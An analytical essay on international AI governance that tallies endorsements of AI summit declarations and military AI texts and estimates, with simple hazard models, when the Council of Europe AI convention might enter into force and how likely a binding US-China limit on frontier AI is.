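Between February 2023 and February 2026, governments endorsed eight prominent texts on AI, none of them legally binding. Four came from the general AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Three came from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States wrote the eighth, also on military AI, and asked other countries to endorse it.

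| Text | Date | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | February 2023 | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led military declaration (revised) | November 2023 | 58 by end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul | September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes |
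| REAIM, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes |

The count for Bletchley comes from the UK government (2023), and those for the two Seoul texts and the US-led declaration come from Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris list, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade published the full New Delhi list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the three military summits, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the latest summit's endorsers.

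Neither leading AI power has endorsed these texts consistently. The United States did not endorse the Paris text but endorsed the New Delhi one, and it stopped endorsing the military texts in 2026. China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement but endorsed the next two general texts. It has endorsed no military text since 2023.

Britain hosted the first general summit but later declined to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said it contained little on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Yet a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less on the subject.

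Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but the New Delhi text is much milder. At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most advanced models could pose risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The word "risk" does not appear in the New Delhi text, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Some of the growth also reflects wider attendance, since Britain invited a small group to Bletchley and people from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit.

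The United States weakened its own declaration to attract support. Few countries had endorsed the first version, so the United States removed a reference to AI in nuclear command and control. Some governments thought the reference would legitimise nuclear weapons. Endorsements then rose quickly. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists 32 states on 1 November 2023, and Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, reported 47 later that month. There were 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only four more states endorsed the declaration by the end of that year.

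Most signatories of the other declarations also joined early. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and ten more have signed since. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on the New Delhi list when it was released, and the embassy's copy has 89. A declaration's signatory count after a month is therefore a good guide to its final count, which is not true of a treaty.

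### Do countries follow their region, their allies or Washington?

Full lists for three of the texts make a rough test possible. The United States endorsed only the one in the middle column.

| Group | Paris | New Delhi | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| NATO members outside the EU | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| South Asia | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
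| Africa | 7 of 54 | 12 of 54 | 4 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 of 33 | 10 of 33 | 3 of 33 |

EU membership predicts endorsement best. This is only partly a regional effect, because EU governments coordinate their foreign policies, so their 27 endorsements are closer to one decision than to 27. Countries are also more likely to endorse when the host is in their region. India was the only South Asian country to endorse the Paris statement, but when India hosted, every other country in the region except Pakistan and Afghanistan joined it in endorsing.

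Much of the apparent effect of NATO membership seems to come from its overlap with EU membership. Of the nine NATO members outside the EU, only Canada and Norway endorsed the Paris statement. Six of the nine endorsed the A Coruña text even though the United States did not, so they were not simply copying it.

American participation explains less of the difference in totals than it appears to. The United States declined to join in Paris but joined in New Delhi, where 35 other countries also appeared on the list for the first time. These included Cuba, Iran and Russia, which are very unlikely to have been following the American example.

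The military texts are better evidence of American influence because they allow the same countries to be compared on the same subject. At least ten states that the U.S. State Department (2023) listed as endorsing its declaration are missing from the Spanish list, including the NATO members Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates in A Coruña said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. Estonia and Poland also stayed out. Like Latvia and Lithuania, they depend heavily on American protection against Russia. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which also border Russia, endorsed the A Coruña text.

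The form of a text can matter more than any of this. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea put much of the content of the second REAIM text into a UN General Assembly resolution. Palayer and Bruun report that the resolution won 159 votes, while the original text had 63 endorsements. Voting for a resolution is routine for a UN diplomat, but endorsing a summit text takes a separate decision in the capital.

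Of the seven summit texts, the United States endorsed five, China endorsed four, and both endorsed three. If their decisions were unrelated, both would endorse about 2.9 texts on average (7 × 5/7 × 4/7). The record therefore shows no sign that either country's decisions influenced the other's, but seven cases are far too few to rule it out.

### The next declaration

If the next AI summit produces a text as mild as New Delhi's, between 87 and 103 countries might endorse it. Of the 58 countries that endorsed the Paris statement, 51 (88%) also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. If the same share of New Delhi's 87 countries endorsed the next text, that would be 77. Another 10 to 26 would join them if between a tenth and a quarter of the 106 other UN members endorsed it. That range is a guess. About a quarter of the countries that had not endorsed the Paris statement endorsed the New Delhi Declaration,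 but India's neighbours raised that share.

A text with more definite commitments would probably attract 45 to 65 countries, the range for the three REAIM texts and the US-led declaration.

The United States and China both endorsed three of the seven summit texts, so 43% is a natural starting point for the chance that both endorse the next one. That estimate should change a great deal with the wording. As a matter of judgement, 60% seems about right for another mild text and 10% for one that endorses limits on AI development, given how firmly President Trump has opposed regulation. Endorsing either kind of text would leave both countries free to carry on as before.

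### When the Council of Europe's convention could enter into force

The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, 20 states had signed and none had ratified. Based on the signature dates on Overheid.nl, their combined time since signing was 33 years. Adding the EU, which ratified 20 months after signing, gives one ratification in about 34 years of waiting, or a hazard of roughly 0.03 per year.

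One ratification is a very weak basis for an estimate, and the first two years are probably unrepresentative because legislatures need time to approve a treaty. The table therefore uses three illustrative hazards. It leaves out the United States and assumes that the other 19 signatory states decide independently and have the same hazard from October 2026 onwards. The dates allow three months between the last ratification needed and the convention taking effect.

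| Assumed yearly hazard | In force by February 2029 | In force by February 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 46% | 91% |
| 0.20 | 93% | Over 99% |

None of these states has ratified so far, which counts against the highest figure. If the hazard had been 0.20 from the start, the chance of seeing no ratifications would have been less than 0.1%. Even at 0.10, it would have been only about 3%.

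Earlier Council of Europe conventions suggest that ratification of the AI convention will speed up. Six of them also needed five ratifications, including three by member states, to enter into force. The cybercrime convention took 2 years and 7 months from opening, and those on child sexual abuse and organ trafficking took up to 2 years and 11 months. The conventions on counterfeit medicines, cultural property and match-fixing took between 4 and 5 years. The median is about three and a half years, which for the AI convention would mean early 2028. All six entered into force, so the comparison is somewhat optimistic, and the AI convention has only one ratification after two years.

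A hazard of 0.10 is a fair compromise between the slow start and this record. It implies a slightly less than even chance that the convention will be in force by February 2029. For February 2031, 85% seems safer than the table's 91%, because the signatories' decisions are not fully independent. Seven of them are candidates for EU membership, and their decisions could all speed up or stall with their accession talks.

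At the same hazard, 11 of the 19 states, or 57%, would have ratified by late 2034, ten years after the convention opened. High-income countries happen to have ratified the same share of the environmental treaties open to them. Europe has little room for growth, since 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have already signed. New signatures have also become rarer each year. Most later growth would have to come from countries outside Europe that the members invite to accede.

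Allowing for error in both directions, the convention will probably have between 10 and 20 parties in late 2034, or 36 to 46 countries if the EU's members are counted separately. The United States is unlikely to be one of them. The average hazard, lowered for the supermajority rule, implies about a 10% chance that it joins within eight years, and even that seems too high given the present administration's hostility to global governance.

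### Two states and a limit on frontier AI

A frontier AI limit needs both the United States and China, so a similar count of members would reveal very little about it. If all 193 UN members had an annual hazard of 0.02, about 35 would join within ten years. But if they decided independently, the chance that both the United States and China would be among them is only 3.3%.

Over five years, a state with a hazard of 0.02 has a 9.6% chance of ratifying (1 − 0.98⁵). The chance that two such states both ratify depends on how closely their decisions are linked:

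P(both) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is each state's own chance of ratifying, and r is the correlation between their decisions. The chance that both ratify is 0.9% if they decide independently (r = 0) and 9.6% if their decisions always coincide (r = 1). A negative r would mean that one government's ratification makes the other more inclined to race, and could reduce the chance to zero.

| Yearly hazard for each state | Each state's five-year chance | Both, independent | Both, r = 0.5 | Both, always coinciding |
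|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 22.6% | 5.1% | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.10 | 41.0% | 16.8% | 28.9% | 41.0% |

At low hazards, the link between the two decisions matters more than the hazards. Making the decisions coincide raises the joint chance tenfold in the first row, while raising both hazards to 0.05 without linking the decisions raises it less than sixfold. An entry rule that binds neither founder until both have ratified is the obvious way to link them.

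All these figures are illustrative, and they assume that a treaty is already open for ratification. The hazard of 0.02 comes from treaties that governments had finished negotiating, whereas the United States and China have so far agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. A forecast therefore needs two steps:

1. The chance that the two governments agree on a binding text by the end of 2031, put here at 10%.
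2. The chance that both are bound by it before the end of that year if they do, put here at 30%.

These two probabilities are judgements, and together they give 3%. The first is low because neither government has proposed such a limit, and because countries with a powerful technology tend to resist rules on it. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The second is much higher than the average hazard implies, because leaders who sign a treaty with a rival usually want it to take effect. The US Senate consented to the 1987 missile treaty within six months of signing, but it never voted on SALT II. Inputs of 5% and 20% would give 1%, and inputs of 20% and 50% would give 10%.

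A reciprocal limit without a treaty, like the one that has mostly kept nuclear powers from testing their weapons, is more likely than a treaty because it wouldn't need Senate approval. It would also be easier to abandon.

### What could raise the hazard

For two states to have a 50% chance of both ratifying within five years, each would need an annual ratification hazard of 0.13 if their decisions always coincided, or 0.22 if their decisions were independent. These hazards are roughly six to eleven times the average, and routine diplomacy is unlikely to produce so large an increase.

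A serious AI incident that frightened both governments might raise each one's hazard of ratifying and link their decisions. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war at one in three or higher. Within a year, both countries had ratified a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

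But the two countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had already done much of the work. They also left underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, out of the ban. The attacks of September 2001 led to a similar rush of signatures for the terrorism financing convention, which was already written.

A brief shock can have a large effect if a text is ready to ratify. If an incident raises both states' hazards to 0.30 for one year before they return to 0.02, each state's five-year chance is 35%, and the joint chance is between 13% and 35%. If the governments spend that year drafting, most of the effect is gone before they have anything to ratify. This supports Scher and colleagues' argument that somebody should prepare the measures before leaders want them. They also set out a version of their agreement that would build up in stages from present conditions.

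Better verification would take longer to have an effect. Some researchers have proposed technology that would let each member stop the others' AI infrastructure by withholding a key. If the technology worked, a government would no longer have to rely on catching a violation and then persuading others to respond. Each founder could also make its own restraint depend on the other's, which would link their decisions more closely. But Scher and colleagues warn that verification may get harder with delay, as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

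Calls for pacing by AI companies are probably the weakest of the three influences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown, which President Trump rejected. Support from companies would weaken the lobbying against a treaty, making it easier for senators to vote for it. If that support raised both hazards from 0.02 to 0.03, the joint chance of accession, assuming independent decisions, would rise from 0.9% to 2%, which is still very small.

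### How long a limit might last

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich, examines how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties in the survey sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly have clauses for individual members that want to leave.

Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety would justify raising the limit on training. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

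The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. The table compares the notice period with those in past treaties.

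| Agreement | Notice | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| New START (US–Russian nuclear arms) | 3 months | Russia suspended participation, 2023 |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months | None |
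| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after three years | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months | Japan gave notice, 1934 |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. A four-month notice period is short by general standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, but ordinary for arms control.

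A founder leaving the agreement is a greater danger than an outsider catching up, which is the case the scenario covers. The founder could use the four-month notice period to hire researchers and prepare its data centres, then start training as soon as it was free. A longer period would give the other founder more time to persuade it to stay, but would also make cheating more tempting for a government that believed it could not wait. METR estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling in under four months, so a notice period of a year or two, as in three of these treaties, could outlast the situation it was meant for.

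Finke acknowledges that the fixed term also has a drawback. Developers that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year or two preparing for a race, and everyone with an interest in ending it would know when to apply pressure.

Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow give a rough idea of how long an AI agreement might last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the intermediate-range missile treaty, START and New START were in full operation for about 88 years in total. Counting Russia's suspension of New START, three of the four ended early, a rate of 3.4% a year. At that rate, an agreement has an 84% chance of lasting five years. An AI agreement would probably do worse, because a lead in AI can change within months, while the balance between nuclear arsenals changed slowly. If its chance of lasting five years were 70%, the 3% forecast for a binding limit by the end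 of 2031 would fall to about 2% for a limit that also lasted five years.

### Comparing these forecasts with expected dates for advanced AI

At an annual hazard of 0.02, a state takes 34 years to become more likely than not to have ratified a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts who expect AI to automate its own research much sooner, with median dates ranging from 2028 to 2033.

Both could be right, because the experts were predicting the arrival of a technology, while the hazard is an average over treaties on subjects where a few years' delay usually did a government little harm. If the US and Chinese governments came to share the experts' expectations, they would see delay as much more harmful, and the average hazard would no longer describe them. They might also race harder, so an earlier date for advanced AI does not necessarily make an agreement more likely.

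Forecasts of AI agreements can also differ widely because forecasters word the question differently, even when they agree about what is likely to happen. If the question is whether the United States and China will reach any agreement on AI, they already did in September 2026, when they agreed to the dialogue and incident channel that Berkowitz described. The chance that both endorse another mild summit text is around 60%, while the chance that both are bound by a cap on training before 2032 is around 3%.
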